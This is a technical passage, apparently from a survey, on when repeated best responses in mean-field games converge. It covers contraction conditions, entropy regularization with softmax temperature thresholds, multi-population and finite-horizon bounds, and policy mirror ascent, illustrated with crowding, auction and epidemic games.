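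The result shows that suitable speeds exist, but it doesn't give practical ones. One condition limits β_a/β_c to a product of constants that includes a factor of at most exp(−2T(34K² + 25.5K)). For K = 1 and T = 1, that factor is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵².

The theorem also has no explicit counterpart to |b| < a. It requires each agent's problem to have strong own curvature, and it assumes that a unique equilibrium exists and that the control and the population stay within fixed bounds throughout training. The last assumption can implicitly limit how strongly agents react to one another. Suppose that agents start at positions that average 0, move for one unit of time, and minimize half their squared velocity plus half the squared distance between their final position and three times the population's average final position. If that average is z, the agents' best responses give an average final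 position of 1.5z. The only equilibrium has z = 0, and each agent's own problem has the required curvature. But if the population average is 0.1, agents aim for an average of 0.15, the population average moves toward 0.15, and it keeps drifting away from 0 without limit, however slow the updates are.

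## When do repeated best responses converge?

Gradient learners change their policies a little at a time. The classical way to compute a mean-field equilibrium takes much bigger steps, because everybody jumps straight to a best response. It repeats a loop:

1. Fix a population distribution μ.
2. Find the best policy against μ. This is an ordinary single-agent problem, since μ does not react.
3. Work out the population that results if everybody follows that policy, and go back to step 1 with it.

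If the loop leaves a population unchanged, that population and the best response to it form a mean-field equilibrium. In step 3, some algorithms move the population forward by one time step, and others run it until it reaches its long-run distribution.

In the advertising auction that Guo and colleagues study, an advertiser's state is its remaining budget and its action is a bid. The winner pays the second-highest bid, plus a penalty for overspending. Suppose an advertiser with a budget of 3 wins a slot worth 6 at a price of 5, and the penalty rate is 0.2. The reward is (6 − 5) − (1 + 0.2) × (5 − 3) = −1.4, and the budget drops to 0. Against a fixed distribution of budgets and bids, the advertiser can find the best bid for each budget. But if all advertisers adopt this bidding rule, prices and budgets change, and a different rule may be best.

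### The condition d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1

Guo and colleagues' convergence condition uses three Lipschitz constants, all in W1, with policies compared in the state where they differ most.

- d₁ is the most that the best policy moves per unit of change in the population.
- d₂ is the most that the next population moves per unit of change in the policy, for a given current population.
- d₃ is the most that the next population moves per unit of change in the current population, for a given policy.

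If d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1, there is exactly one stationary equilibrium, and the loop converges to it from any start. For the proof, let π and π′ be the best policies against μ and μ′, and let Γ(μ, π) be the next population. Changing the policy and then the population gives

W1(Γ(μ, π), Γ(μ′, π′)) ≤ W1(Γ(μ, π), Γ(μ, π′)) + W1(Γ(μ, π′), Γ(μ′, π′))

The first term on the right is at most d₂ times the distance between the policies, and that distance is at most d₁W1(μ, μ′). The second term is at most d₃W1(μ, μ′). One round of the loop therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most d₁d₂ + d₃. If this sum is less than 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that the loop converges to a unique fixed point.

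The condition is the same if the population settles before each new best response. The long-run distribution has a Lipschitz constant of d₂/(1 − d₃) in the policy, so the loop has the constant d₁d₂/(1 − d₃), which is below 1 exactly when d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1. With d₁d₂ = 0.5 and d₃ = 0.4, the constant is 0.83 with waiting and 0.9 without, but each round takes many population steps when the population must settle first.

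A game on a street of length 1 shows the condition at work. Each agent chooses a position a, and m is the average position of the others. The agent's cost is

(ρ/2)(a − ½)² + k·m·a

so it likes the middle of the street, but going far along costs more if the others are far along. The best position is ½ − (k/ρ)m, or the nearest end of the street if this lies outside it. The average position has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in W1, so d₁ = k/ρ, d₂ = 1 and d₃ = 0. If k/ρ = 0.5 and everyone starts at 1, the averages are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, approaching the equilibrium at 1/3. If k/ρ = 1.5 and the average starts at 0.3, it goes to 0.05, 0.425, 0 and 0.5, and then alternates between 0 and 0.5. The equilibrium is at 0.2, but the agents keep overshooting it.

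### Strong convexity and explicit constants

The best position in this game moves smoothly because the cost curves upwards. The slope of the cost rises by ρ for each unit increase in a, so ρ measures the curvature. A cost is strongly convex with constant ρ if its slope rises by at least ρ per unit everywhere.

Anahtarci and colleagues use this property in games with finitely many states and a continuous range of actions. They assume that the cost of an action, including discounted future costs, is strongly convex in the action, so its slope rises by at least ρ per unit of action. They also assume that the slope at any given action changes by at most K_F times the change in the state, the population or the future values. With a single action dimension and a best action inside the range, the slope at the best action is zero. A change of size Δ shifts that slope by at most K_FΔ, so the best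 action moves by at most (K_F/ρ)Δ. The same bound holds with several action dimensions or a best action at the edge of the range.

The argument fails without curvature. In the crowding game, an agent's expected penalty is linear in its probability of going left, so the best probability jumps from 0 to 1 when the slope changes sign.

The other constants in this model are L for the cost and K for the transitions, each covering the state, the action and the population. Let Q_Lip = L/(1 − γK/2). As the bound on one learner's value showed, an ℓ1 change of 1 in the population changes the optimal values by at most Q_Lip/(1−γ). It can affect the next population in four ways:

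| Effect of an ℓ1 change of 1 in the population | Largest change in the next population |
|---|---|
| Transitions respond to the new crowd | K |
| Some agents start from different states | K/2 |
| Those agents also act differently, because their states differ | KK_F/(2ρ) |
| The best action in every state shifts | (KK_F/ρ)(1 + Q_Lip/(1−γ)) |

Adding these up gives the condition that Anahtarci and colleagues assume:

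(3K/2)(1 + K_F/ρ) + KK_F·Q_Lip/(ρ(1−γ)) < 1

For K = L = 0.1, K_F = ρ and γ = 0.9, the left side is 0.40. At γ = 0.99 it is 1.35, because agents that give more weight to distant rewards react more strongly to a change in the population.

Even with extreme curvature, K must be below 2/3. This excludes the crowding game in which the continuous action is the probability of going left, where K = 2. Anahtarci and colleagues call the contraction requirement restrictive. They note that if the model is known, iterations that mix the old estimate with the new one, such as Mann's, can compute an equilibrium under weaker conditions, but their proof for learners needs the contraction.

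### Finitely many policies

In many reinforcement learning problems, the states and actions are finite and the learner picks the action with the highest Q-value. Cui and Koeppl prove that if the rule for choosing a best policy can produce only finitely many policies, as in these problems, then the loop's map from one population to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz. A map that is not Lipschitz cannot be a contraction, so a contraction argument can prove convergence only when the map is constant.

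The theorem also covers rules that split the probability evenly among tied actions, since these rules can still produce only finitely many policies. With two actions, such a rule has three possible outputs in each state at each time, so in a game with two states and three time steps it can choose among 3⁶ = 729 policies.

Finitely many policies produce finitely many populations, so any two different outputs of the loop are at least some fixed distance g > 0 apart. Suppose two populations μ and μ′, a distance D apart, lead to different outputs. If we divide the straight line between them into n equal steps, the output must change by at least g on at least one step, while the input changes by only D/n. The ratio of output change to input change on that step is at least gn/D, which grows without limit as n does.

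In the crowding game, the loop keeps sending everybody from one side to the other. If 60 per cent of agents start on the left, the share there changes as follows:

0.6 → 0 → 1 → 0 → 1 → …

Here, repeated best responses increase exploitability from the first step. At the 60–40 split, an agent's expected penalty is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and going right reduces it to 0.4, so the exploitability is 0.12. In every later round, all agents are on the same side, and an agent can reduce its penalty from 1 to 0 by switching, so the exploitability is 1.

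Weakening the penalty to 0.01 times the share of agents on the same side makes L_μ 100 times smaller, but the agents switch sides exactly as before. Exploitability falls from 1 to 0.01, so the agents lose little by never settling.

By the same argument, an exact best response in a game with finitely many states and actions either stays the same or jumps as the population changes, so d₁ is either 0 or infinite. The condition d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1 can then hold only if the best response is the same against every population. An auction with finitely many budgets and bids is such a game, so for exact best responses the theorem covers only auctions in which the best bidding rule never depends on the competition.

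### Convergence without a contraction

Cui and Koeppl point out that a loop can converge without being a contraction. They mention a herd of animals that may collectively choose any of several hunting grounds. Similarly, in a version of the crowding game that rewards agents for being on the same side as others, if 60 per cent of agents start on the left, everybody's best response is to go left and stay there. The loop settles after one round from any uneven start. It cannot be a contraction, because a contraction has only one fixed point and this game has three equilibria: everybody on the left, everybody on the right, and an even split.

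The theorem also leaves room for contractions when the set of possible policies is infinite. Suppose that each agent in the original crowding game has a personal cost of going left, and that these costs are spread evenly between −h and h. If a share m went left in the last round, an agent goes left when its cost is below 1 − 2m. As long as this cutoff lies between −h and h, the next share is

½ + (1 − 2m)/(2h)

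so each round multiplies the distance from an even split by −1/h. At h = 2, the shares are 0.6, 0.45, 0.525, 0.4875 and so on. At h = 0.5, they are 0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each agent still switches sides abruptly, but at h = 2 only a few switch in any round. Every cutoff is a different policy, so the theorem does not apply.

Another approach, called fictitious play, is to respond to the average of all past populations. If the crowding game starts at 0.6, the next averages are 0.3, 0.53, 0.4 and 0.52, and they approach 0.5. Cui and Koeppl averaged both populations and policies over 10,000 rounds in the crowding game, a rock–paper–scissors game and an epidemic game. The averages reached the exact equilibrium only in the crowding game.

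The exact loop did not converge in these games but entered a limit cycle. In a larger taxi game, where Cui and Koeppl trained a neural network to find the best response in each round, the policy alternated between two modes, as in the crowding game.

### Best responses from estimated values

When learners estimate their Q-values from experience, a small error can also change which action looks best. Suppose the crowding population is at its equilibrium, and the agents estimate the penalty at 0.505 on the left and 0.495 on the right. An exact best response then sends everybody to the right. A Boltzmann (softmax) policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, the share on the left falls only from 0.5 to 0.4975.

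Guo and colleagues report this instability for Q-learning placed naively inside the best-response loop. Their algorithm, GMF-Q, replaces the exact best response with a Boltzmann policy. In repeated advertising auctions, GMF-Q converged more reliably and learned more accurately than existing multi-agent algorithms. These results apply to the smoothed algorithm, whose policies respond continuously to the population, and are not evidence that the exact loop would converge.

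### Several populations

A city's traffic may include commuters and delivery drivers, who have different goals but share the roads. With N such populations, a change in one can affect all the others, and no single Lipschitz constant describes the best-response loop well. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms...*, use a matrix instead. They assume finitely many states and actions, and they add a strongly convex term with weight ρᵢ to each population i's cost. This term makes the population's best policy unique and Lipschitz, but the equilibrium they compute is that of the modified game.

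Let Lᵢ and Kᵢ be the cost and transition constants of population i, and γᵢ its discount factor. Define

cᵢ = KᵢLᵢ/(ρᵢ(1 − γᵢKᵢ/2))

bᵢ = Kᵢ + cᵢ/(1−γᵢ)

aᵢ = (Kᵢ + cᵢ)/2

If any population's distribution changes by 1 in ℓ1 norm, population i's next distribution changes by at most bᵢ, because its transitions and best policy change in response. If the change is in population i's own distribution, the bound increases by aᵢ, because some of its agents now start from different states. Aydın and Başar print aᵢ with cᵢ/(1−γᵢ) instead of cᵢ. The extra factor of 1/(1−γᵢ) is unnecessary, because aᵢ compares the actions in two states under the same Q-values. *Infinite Horizon Mean-Field Terminal Value Problem* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) omits it.

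These numbers form a matrix with aᵢ + bᵢ on the diagonal and bᵢ everywhere else in row i. Multiplying this matrix by the list of current population changes gives upper bounds on the changes one round later. The changes converge to zero if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

The eigenvalues of a large matrix generally have no closed formula, but this one has a simple structure. Let λ be the spectral radius and h an eigenvector with positive entries that add up to H. Row i states that aᵢhᵢ + bᵢH = λhᵢ, so hᵢ = bᵢH/(λ − aᵢ). Adding up all the rows and dividing by H gives

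Σ bᵢ/(λ − aᵢ) = 1

The left side falls as λ rises, so λ is below 1 exactly when every aᵢ is below 1 and

Σ bᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) < 1

For example, let a₁ = 0.2, b₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.05 and b₂ = 0.1. The sum is 0.625 + 0.105 = 0.73, which is below 1, so the loop converges. The changes need not shrink in every round, though. If both populations initially change by 0.1, the bound on the first population's change is 0.12 after one round, 0.097 after two and 0.075 after three. A test that required the largest change to shrink in every round would reject this game.

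With N identical populations, the condition is a + Nb < 1. For K = 0.2, c = 0.08 and γ = 0.8, a is 0.14 and b is 0.6. The sum is 0.74 for one population, which meets the condition, and 1.34 for two, which does not. The matrix contains only the sizes of the effects, so it does not account for reactions that would cancel each other.

### Finite horizons

Populations can also change over time at equilibrium. Guo and colleagues note that this can happen even in infinite-horizon games, whereas a single agent's optimal policy over an infinite horizon, if unique, does not depend on time. In a game with a fixed starting population and T steps, the best-response loop updates the whole sequence of population distributions.

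For a single population, let δ_t be the change in the distribution at time t. The policy at time t responds to the population at that time and, with discounting, to all later ones. After one round, the change at time t + 1 is therefore at most

(K + a + c)δ_t + c(γδ_{t+1} + γ²δ_{t+2} + …)

Suppose that δ_t is at most x·rᵗ for some positive number r below 1/γ. Substituting this and dividing by x·rᵗ⁺¹ shows that one round multiplies the bound by

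(K + a + c)/r + cγ/(1 − γr)

If this factor is below 1 for some permitted r, the loop converges for every horizon. A larger r reduces the first term, which accounts for how changes affect later times, and increases the second, which accounts for how future changes affect earlier actions through the agents' plans.

A stationary population is the same at all times, so any change in it is too, and r must be 1. The factor is then the stationary constant, K + a + c/(1−γ). In a finite-horizon game, r can take other values, so the smallest factor is never larger than the stationary constant and can be much smaller. For one population, the smallest factor is γ(√(K + a + c) + √c)². The table gives both factors for K = 0.2 and c = 0.08.

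| γ | Stationary constant | Smallest finite-horizon factor | Best r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 8.34 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The stationary constant grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but the finite-horizon factor never exceeds 0.87 in this example.

Several populations over T steps would require the spectral radius of a matrix with N(T−1) rows, which is 300 for three populations and 101 steps. Aydın and Başar reduce the problem to a search over one number. The loop converges for every horizon if some r below every 1/γᵢ and above every aᵢ satisfies

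Σ [(Kᵢ + cᵢ)/r + cᵢγᵢ/(1 − γᵢr)] / (1 − aᵢ/r) < 1

They also prove the converse for the matrices: if the spectral radii stay below 1 in the limit of long horizons, such an r exists. The search is therefore no more conservative than the full matrix calculation, although the matrix itself is a worst-case bound.

Repeated best responses can converge at every horizon without a guarantee that a long game resembles an endless one. Suppose two equilibria differ by a fixed amount near time T because one game ends there and the other continues. The weighted bound limits their difference at an earlier time t to a constant times r^(t−T). As T grows, this limit shrinks if r > 1, but grows and gives no information if r < 1. At γ = 0.9 in the table, the factor is below 1 only for values of r below 1, so the loop finds the unique equilibrium for each horizon, but the theory does not guarantee that early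 behaviour becomes independent of the horizon. Whenever the stationary condition holds, some r slightly above 1 also works, so Aydın and Başar obtain a convergence rate in all such cases.

### Continuous time

In *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games*, Yan, Aydın and Başar (2026) prove a contraction condition that is the same for every horizon. They study agents that jump between states at random times, with an entropy term of weight τ in their cost. Without discounting, contraction conditions in continuous time usually become harder to meet as the horizon grows.

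Let δ be the discount rate, so that a cost t time units away has weight e^(−δt), and let q be the fastest rate at which an agent can leave its state. Write B = 2q. L_Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the jump rates in the population, with changes in the rates measured as half their ℓ1 distance. In the proof, population differences grow forwards in time at a rate of at most B + 2L_Λ, and differences in values fade backwards in time at a rate of at least δ − B. Weighting time t by e^(ηt) controls both if η lies between these two rates. The best choice of η gives the contraction factor

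C/(√(δ − B − 2L_Λ) − √B)²

where C is proportional to B/τ and grows with the effect of the population on costs and jump rates. The weight e^(ηt) corresponds to r = e^η, which is always above 1 here. This is why the same condition also covers the infinite horizon, apart from a term for the final cost that disappears, and why the finite-horizon equilibrium at time t differs from the infinite-horizon one by at most a constant times e^(−η(T−t)).

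In a numerical example, the exact factor of the bounding operator is 0.39 for a horizon of 5, 0.56 for 10, 0.66 for 20 and 0.71 for 100, and its limit as the horizon grows is 0.712. The example sets B + 2L_Λ to 0.2 and B to 0.3, which is impossible because L_Λ cannot be negative. If B + 2L_Λ is 0.3, its smallest possible value, the limit is 0.83, so the operator still contracts.

The condition holds only for very impatient agents, since η exists only if δ > 4q + 2L_Λ. If agents move at most once every ten time units on average, δ must exceed 0.4, and a cost ten time units away then has less than 2 per cent of its original weight. Part of this requirement comes from the proof. Random jumps at fixed rates never increase the ℓ1 distance between two populations, so that distance grows at a rate of at most 2L_Λ. Averaging over next states never increases a difference in values, so value differences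 decay at the full rate δ. With these two facts, a suitable η would exist whenever δ > 2L_Λ, though the contraction factor would still have to be below 1.

### Reaching a stationary equilibrium through finite games

Agents in a finite-horizon game usually behave differently near the end because they have no future to plan for. Aydın and colleagues remove this effect by adding a terminal Q-function that represents the costs after the last step. They look for one that stays the same after one more step of backward calculation. The finite-horizon equilibrium then connects to a stationary continuation, and the limits of such equilibria as the horizon grows are stationary equilibria.

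The search converges if the finite-horizon loop is a contraction and the discount factor is small enough. These requirements can be weaker than the stationary condition. The method can also work in games with several stationary equilibria, where the stationary loop cannot be a contraction. Aydın and colleagues give an example in which it finds a stationary equilibrium but earlier algorithms fail.

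The limit argument also requires each terminal Q-function to have only one solution when the calculation runs backwards indefinitely. Aydın and colleagues prove this for sufficiently large discount factors, because the terminal Q-function determines the past only if successive Q-functions are strongly linked. The search, however, needs a small discount factor, so uniqueness remains an extra assumption for many games.

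## How does rewarding randomness restore stability, and what does it cost?

An exact best response in a finite game jumps when a change in the crowd's behaviour changes which action is best, so the best-response loop cannot contract unless the best response never changes. Most convergence proofs for finite games avoid the jump by adding a bonus for randomised policies to each agent's reward, which makes the best policy shift gradually from one action to another. However, the loop then finds an equilibrium of the modified game, in which agents sometimes take inferior actions.

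### Why the best policy becomes smooth

Consider one state, with a Q-value Q(a) for each action. With the bonus, the agent chooses the probabilities u(a) that maximise

F(u) = Σ u(a)Q(a) − Ω(u)

where Ω is strongly convex with constant ρ in the ℓ1 distance. If u is the best policy and v is any other, strong convexity implies that

F(u) − F(v) ≥ (ρ/2)‖u − v‖₁²

The usual choice for −Ω is τ times the entropy −Σ u(a) log u(a), which is 0 for a deterministic policy and log |A| for the uniform policy over |A| actions. The best policy u is then the softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). The shortfall F(u) − F(v) of any other policy v equals τ · KL(v‖u). By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least (τ/2)‖u − v‖₁², so ρ = τ.

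Now let the Q-values change from Q to Q′ and the best policy from u to u′. Writing the inequality once for each set of Q-values and adding the two makes the Ω terms cancel:

Σ (Q(a) − Q′(a))(u(a) − u′(a)) ≥ ρ‖u − u′‖₁²

The left side is at most the largest change in any Q-value times ‖u − u′‖₁. Dividing by ρ‖u − u′‖₁ gives

‖u − u′‖₁ ≤ (1/ρ) · max |Q(a) − Q′(a)|

Anahtarci and colleagues prove this bound through the duality between strongly convex and smooth functions. Raising every Q-value by the same amount doesn't change the policy, so the bound can be tightened by replacing the largest change in Q-values with half the gap between the largest and smallest changes. Akbaş and colleagues derive this tighter bound for softmax policies.

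Suppose two actions have equal Q-values and one then rises by 0.01. The spread is 0.01, so at τ = 0.1 the policy changes by at most 0.01/(2τ) = 0.05 in ℓ1 distance. The probability of the better action can therefore rise from 0.5 to at most 0.525, and the softmax formula gives 0.52498. Without the bonus, that probability would jump to 1.

### The crowding game at different temperatures

If a share x of the agents goes left in the crowding game, the penalty is x on the left and 1 − x on the right. The Q-value of going left is therefore higher by 1 − 2x, and the next share under a softmax policy is

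f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 2x)/τ))

The slope of f has size (2/τ) · f(x)(1 − f(x)). f is steepest at x = ½, where the slope has size 1/(2τ), so the loop is a contraction when τ is above ½. In the table, 90 per cent of agents start on the left.

| Round | τ = 1 | τ = 0.45 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.145 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.829 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
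| 4 | 0.523 | 0.800 | 0.979 |
| Long run | 0.5 | 0.24 and 0.76 in turn | 0.02 and 0.98 in turn |

The even split is an equilibrium at every temperature τ, but when τ is below ½, agents that start anywhere else overshoot it. The swings are small just below this threshold and approach those of the exact best-response loop as τ falls.

Cui and Koeppl prove a general threshold for finite-horizon games. Let K_Q be the Lipschitz constant of the Q-values in the population and K_Ψ that of the population in the policy, both with total variation as the distance between distributions. Their agents can also have a prior q, a reference policy from which they pay a cost to deviate. With a uniform prior, this is the ordinary entropy bonus. The loop contracts if τ is above

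½|A|(|A| − 1) · K_QK_Ψ · (q_max/q_min)²

where q_max and q_min are the largest and smallest probabilities in the prior. In the crowding game K_Q = K_Ψ = 1, so the threshold is τ = 1, twice the true value.

The gap widens as the number of actions grows, and with ten actions the first factor is 45. The 1/ρ bound above gives a threshold of K_QK_Ψ/2 for any number of actions and any prior. A prior only adds τ log q(a) to each Q-value, and this term cancels when one compares the policies for two populations.

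### Long horizons

Anahtarci and colleagues apply the same idea to discounted games in which the population is constant over time. Their constant K limits the ℓ1 change in the transition probabilities: at most K if the agent's state changes, 2K if its action changes, and K per unit of change in the population. L limits the change in reward in the same way. With L̄ = L/(1 − γK/2), the loop contracts if

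1.5K + 1.5 · L̄K/(ρ(1−γ)) < 1

The terms cover the same four effects as the condition for strongly convex costs. New transition probabilities and different starting states account for 1.5K. Two thirds of the second term come from the change in the best policy in every state, and one third from agents who act differently because they start from different states. With only one population, Aydın and Başar's matrix gives the same condition.

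For K = L = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, L̄ is 0.22 and the left side is 0.3 + 0.66/ρ, so ρ must exceed 0.94. With an entropy bonus, a ρ this large adds a lot of randomness. The Q-values of two actions in the same state differ by at most 2L̄ = 0.44, so the odds in favour of the better action are at most exp(0.44/0.94) = 1.6. With two actions, an agent chooses the better one at most 62 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.99, ρ must exceed 9.5 and the odds are at most 1.05, so the choice is nearly random.

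Larger rewards do not help, because they raise the required ρ and the gap between the actions by the same factor. At the threshold, the highest possible odds are

exp(2(1−γ)(1 − 1.5K)/(1.5K))

which depends only on K and γ. With K = 0.02, this is about 640 at γ = 0.9 but only 1.9 at γ = 0.99.

The condition for finite-horizon games is weaker. In the same example, Aydın and Başar's condition requires a ρ of only about 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.42 at γ = 0.99 once the unnecessary factor of 1/(1−γ) is removed from its matrix.

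### Average rewards and the spread of Q-values

The factor 1/(1−γ) would be infinite for agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. In October 2026, Akbaş and colleagues proved a contraction for this case, with an entropy bonus and finitely many states and actions. Q-values in an average-reward problem are defined only up to a constant, so the proof measures a change in Q-values by its spread.

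The proof again uses ε, the next-state probability guaranteed for every state, action and population. Because this share of the next-state distribution is always the same, averaging over next states shrinks the spread of any function by a factor of 1 − ε, and ε takes over the role of 1 − γ. One round of the loop has a Lipschitz constant of at most

1 − ε + K + KC/(2τ), where C = (2L/ε)(1 + K/ε)

It is a contraction if K < ε and

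τ > KL(ε + K)/(ε²(ε − K))

Here K is defined as before, but changing the action alters the reward by at most L instead of 2L. For K = L = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.37. If K rises to 0.4, the threshold rises to 2.9, and if K reaches 0.5, no temperature is high enough for the theorem to apply.

The same method lowers the threshold in the discounted example. Let E be the spread, over all states and actions, of the change in Q-values per unit of change in the population. New rewards and transitions contribute at most 2L̄ to E. The rest comes from changes in the value of the next state. The next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs differ by at most K + 2K = 3K in ℓ1, so averaging over next states keeps at most 1.5K of the spread. Therefore

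E ≤ 2L̄ + 1.5γK · E

E ≤ 2L̄/(1 − 1.5γK)

The policy changes by at most E/(2ρ), and the condition for a contraction becomes

1.5K + (KL̄/ρ) · (½ + 1/(1 − 1.5γK)) < 1

For K = L = 0.2, the two conditions compare as follows.

| γ | ρ needed, largest change | Highest odds | ρ needed, spread | Highest odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 38 |

Most of the randomness that the first condition requires at long horizons is therefore an artifact of the proof. A new crowd may greatly lower the value of every state, but behaviour doesn't change if all the values fall by the same amount.

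The term 1.5K remains however large the bonus for randomness is. A larger ρ makes policies respond less to the crowd, but the crowd still affects transitions directly. In a game where a majority on one side draws the other agents to that side, the population can have two stable patterns under a single fixed policy, and no bonus removes them.

### Learning without a full best response

Each round of the loop still requires the agents to solve a complete decision problem. Policy mirror ascent, which Yardim and colleagues use instead, takes one step from the current policy π. In each state, the new policy is the u that maximises

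Σ u(a)q(a) − Ω(u) − (1/(2η))‖u − π‖₂²

where q(a) is the Q-value of action a under the current policy, without the bonus for the present step, and ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean distance. The last term penalises large changes, and a larger step size η weakens it. A policy that this update leaves unchanged, together with its long-run population, is an equilibrium of the modified game for any η.

In the crowding game, with Ω(u) = ρ Σ u(a)², one update multiplies the distance from the even split by

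(1 − η)/(1 + 2ρη)

As η grows, the multiplier approaches −1/(2ρ), its value for full best responses in the modified game. If ρ is above ½, the distance shrinks for every step size η. At ρ = 1, the multiplier is 0 for η = 1 and −0.43 for η = 10.

For games with a constant population, Yardim and colleagues prove that the update has a Lipschitz constant below

L_q/ρ + 1/(ηρ)

where L_q depends on γ and the six Lipschitz constants of the rewards and transitions. A contraction thus requires ρ > L_q, the same kind of threshold as for full best responses, and any η above 1/(ρ − L_q) is then large enough. If L_q = 1 and ρ = 2, a step size of 4 gives a constant below 0.63. The population must also settle under every fixed policy, so L_pop must be below 1.

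The theorem requires large steps because its proof overestimates the constant for small ones. As η approaches zero, the policy barely moves and the true constant approaches 1, but the proof's more precise bound approaches the number of actions. Small steps can therefore work even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

In each round of the learning algorithm, all agents keep their policies fixed while one of them estimates its Q-values from its own experience, pausing between updates so that the population can settle. All agents then take one mirror ascent step. The number of time steps grows as 1/error², up to logarithmic factors, where the error is the expected ℓ1 distance from the equilibrium policy. A further error of order 1/√N remains because there are only N agents. Yardim and colleagues compare the 1/error² rate with 1/error⁴ for one earlier method and 1/error^(4|A|) for the Q-learning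 method of Anahtarci and colleagues, where |A| is the number of actions. For two actions and an error of 0.1, the three rates give 100, 10,000 and 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The earlier methods also need a simulator that can start from any population the algorithm requests. Mirror ascent uses a single continuous run of the N agents and controls only their policies, so in a road network, for example, it would not need to arrange the drivers first. A single run is informative only if the agents keep trying every action. A suitable bonus, such as entropy, guarantees this by keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

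The agents can also learn independently, each from its own states, actions and rewards. They need to agree only on the number of rounds. Chance makes their policies drift apart, but the equilibrium requires all the policies to be the same. To keep the drift small, the agents need more data, of order 1/error^(2+a), where a is 0 if the game is smooth enough. Yardim and colleagues suggest that the need for extra data may be an artefact of their proof.

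At a low temperature, errors in the Q-values can cause larger errors in the policy. For their average-reward algorithm, which needs a simulator, Akbaş and colleagues prove a bound on the mean squared error of the Q-values that shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n updates, with constants that do not depend on τ. The bound on the policy's mean squared error has an extra factor of 1/(4τ²), so the same guarantee takes about four times as many updates when the temperature is halved. The constants are also large. With two states, two actions, L = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the bound requires about 43 million updates to guarantee a root mean squared error of 0.1 in the Q-values.

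### How far the new equilibrium is from the old one

Let π be the equilibrium policy of a game with an entropy bonus, and hold the population at its equilibrium distribution. The bonus is never negative, so the best value without it is at most the best value with it. The latter is the value of π plus its discounted bonuses, which are at most τ log |A| per step. In the original game, one agent can therefore gain at most

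τ log |A|/(1−γ)

by deviating from π.

In the discounted example with two actions, this bound is 6.5 for γ = 0.9 and the first threshold of 0.94. No policy can lose more than 2L̄/(1−γ) = 4.4 in that game, so the bound is uninformative. At the lower threshold of 0.12, the bound is 0.8. For γ = 0.99 it is 8.5, and the largest possible loss is 44.

The crowding game has no such bias, since its equilibrium is a coin flip. Cui and Koeppl ran their experiments on a version that doubles the penalty on the right, so its Nash equilibrium has two thirds of the agents on the left. At τ = 1, the softmax equilibrium has 57 per cent on the left and an exploitability of 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

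Lowering the temperature τ moves the equilibrium closer to the original one, but the loop soon stops converging. The slope at the equilibrium reaches 1 at about τ = 0.73, where 58 per cent of agents are on the left and the exploitability is 0.10. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium's exploitability is only 0.02, but the slope is nearly 7 and the agents swing around the equilibrium. In the experiments, the loop converged when τ was about 0.7 or higher.

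The paper's own guarantee for this game holds for τ > 1. That threshold is correct, but the paper's calculation measures the population in ℓ1, where K_Q = 1, while its theorem uses total variation, where K_Q = 2. With K_Q = 2, the theorem gives a threshold of 2, and the sharper threshold K_QK_Ψ/2 gives 1.

Cui and Koeppl also prove that as τ approaches zero, the softmax equilibria become approximate Nash equilibria of the original game with sufficiently many agents, to any desired accuracy. An equilibrium exists at every temperature, but convergence is guaranteed only at high ones. Whether some temperature is both high enough to converge and low enough to be accurate depends on the game.

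### Exploitability across temperatures

In the epidemic game of Cui and Koeppl, 60 per cent of agents start out infected. At each of 50 steps, an agent loses 1 point of reward if it is infected and 0.5 if it keeps its distance. Healthy agents who go out catch the disease with probability 0.81 times the infected share, and infected agents recover with probability 0.3. As the temperature was lowered, the loop converged more slowly until it entered a limit cycle. The lowest temperature that still converged gave a lower exploitability than either the exact loop or the uniform policy. With a uniform prior, the lowest average exploitability was about 0.281.

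At a low enough temperature, the agents behave plausibly. Healthy agents keep their distance while infections are high, then mix distancing and not distancing once the risk of infection balances the penalty for distancing. They stop distancing near the end because later infections no longer matter.

At some temperatures in the cycling range, exploitability was lower at certain moments. An agent could in principle stop at such a moment, but Cui and Koeppl point out that it is unclear beforehand when to stop. The loop needed a higher temperature to converge when a neural network estimated the Q-values than when they were calculated exactly.

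In the taxi game, the bonus did not improve on the exact loop. The policy kept oscillating at the temperatures tried, and a temperature high enough to stop the oscillation would bring it close to the uniform policy. The uniform policy has an exploitability of about 35, since most states require a specific action, such as picking up a waiting passenger.

### Prior descent

Such a game needs a better prior than the uniform policy. Cui and Koeppl propose prior descent, which runs the loop until it settles, uses the resulting policy as the new prior, and repeats. If the prior stops changing, the policy and the prior are the same, so staying close to the prior no longer distorts behaviour. All the actions in use must then have equal Q-values, as in an equilibrium of the original game.

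In the crowding game with the doubled penalty, the share on the left at τ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.571, 0.611, 0.634 and 0.647, approaching two thirds. Exploitability falls from 0.25 to 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. The temperature can stay at 1, and the inner loop converges for every prior because its slope is at most 0.75. But the theorem's threshold rises with (q_max/q_min)² as the prior becomes less even.

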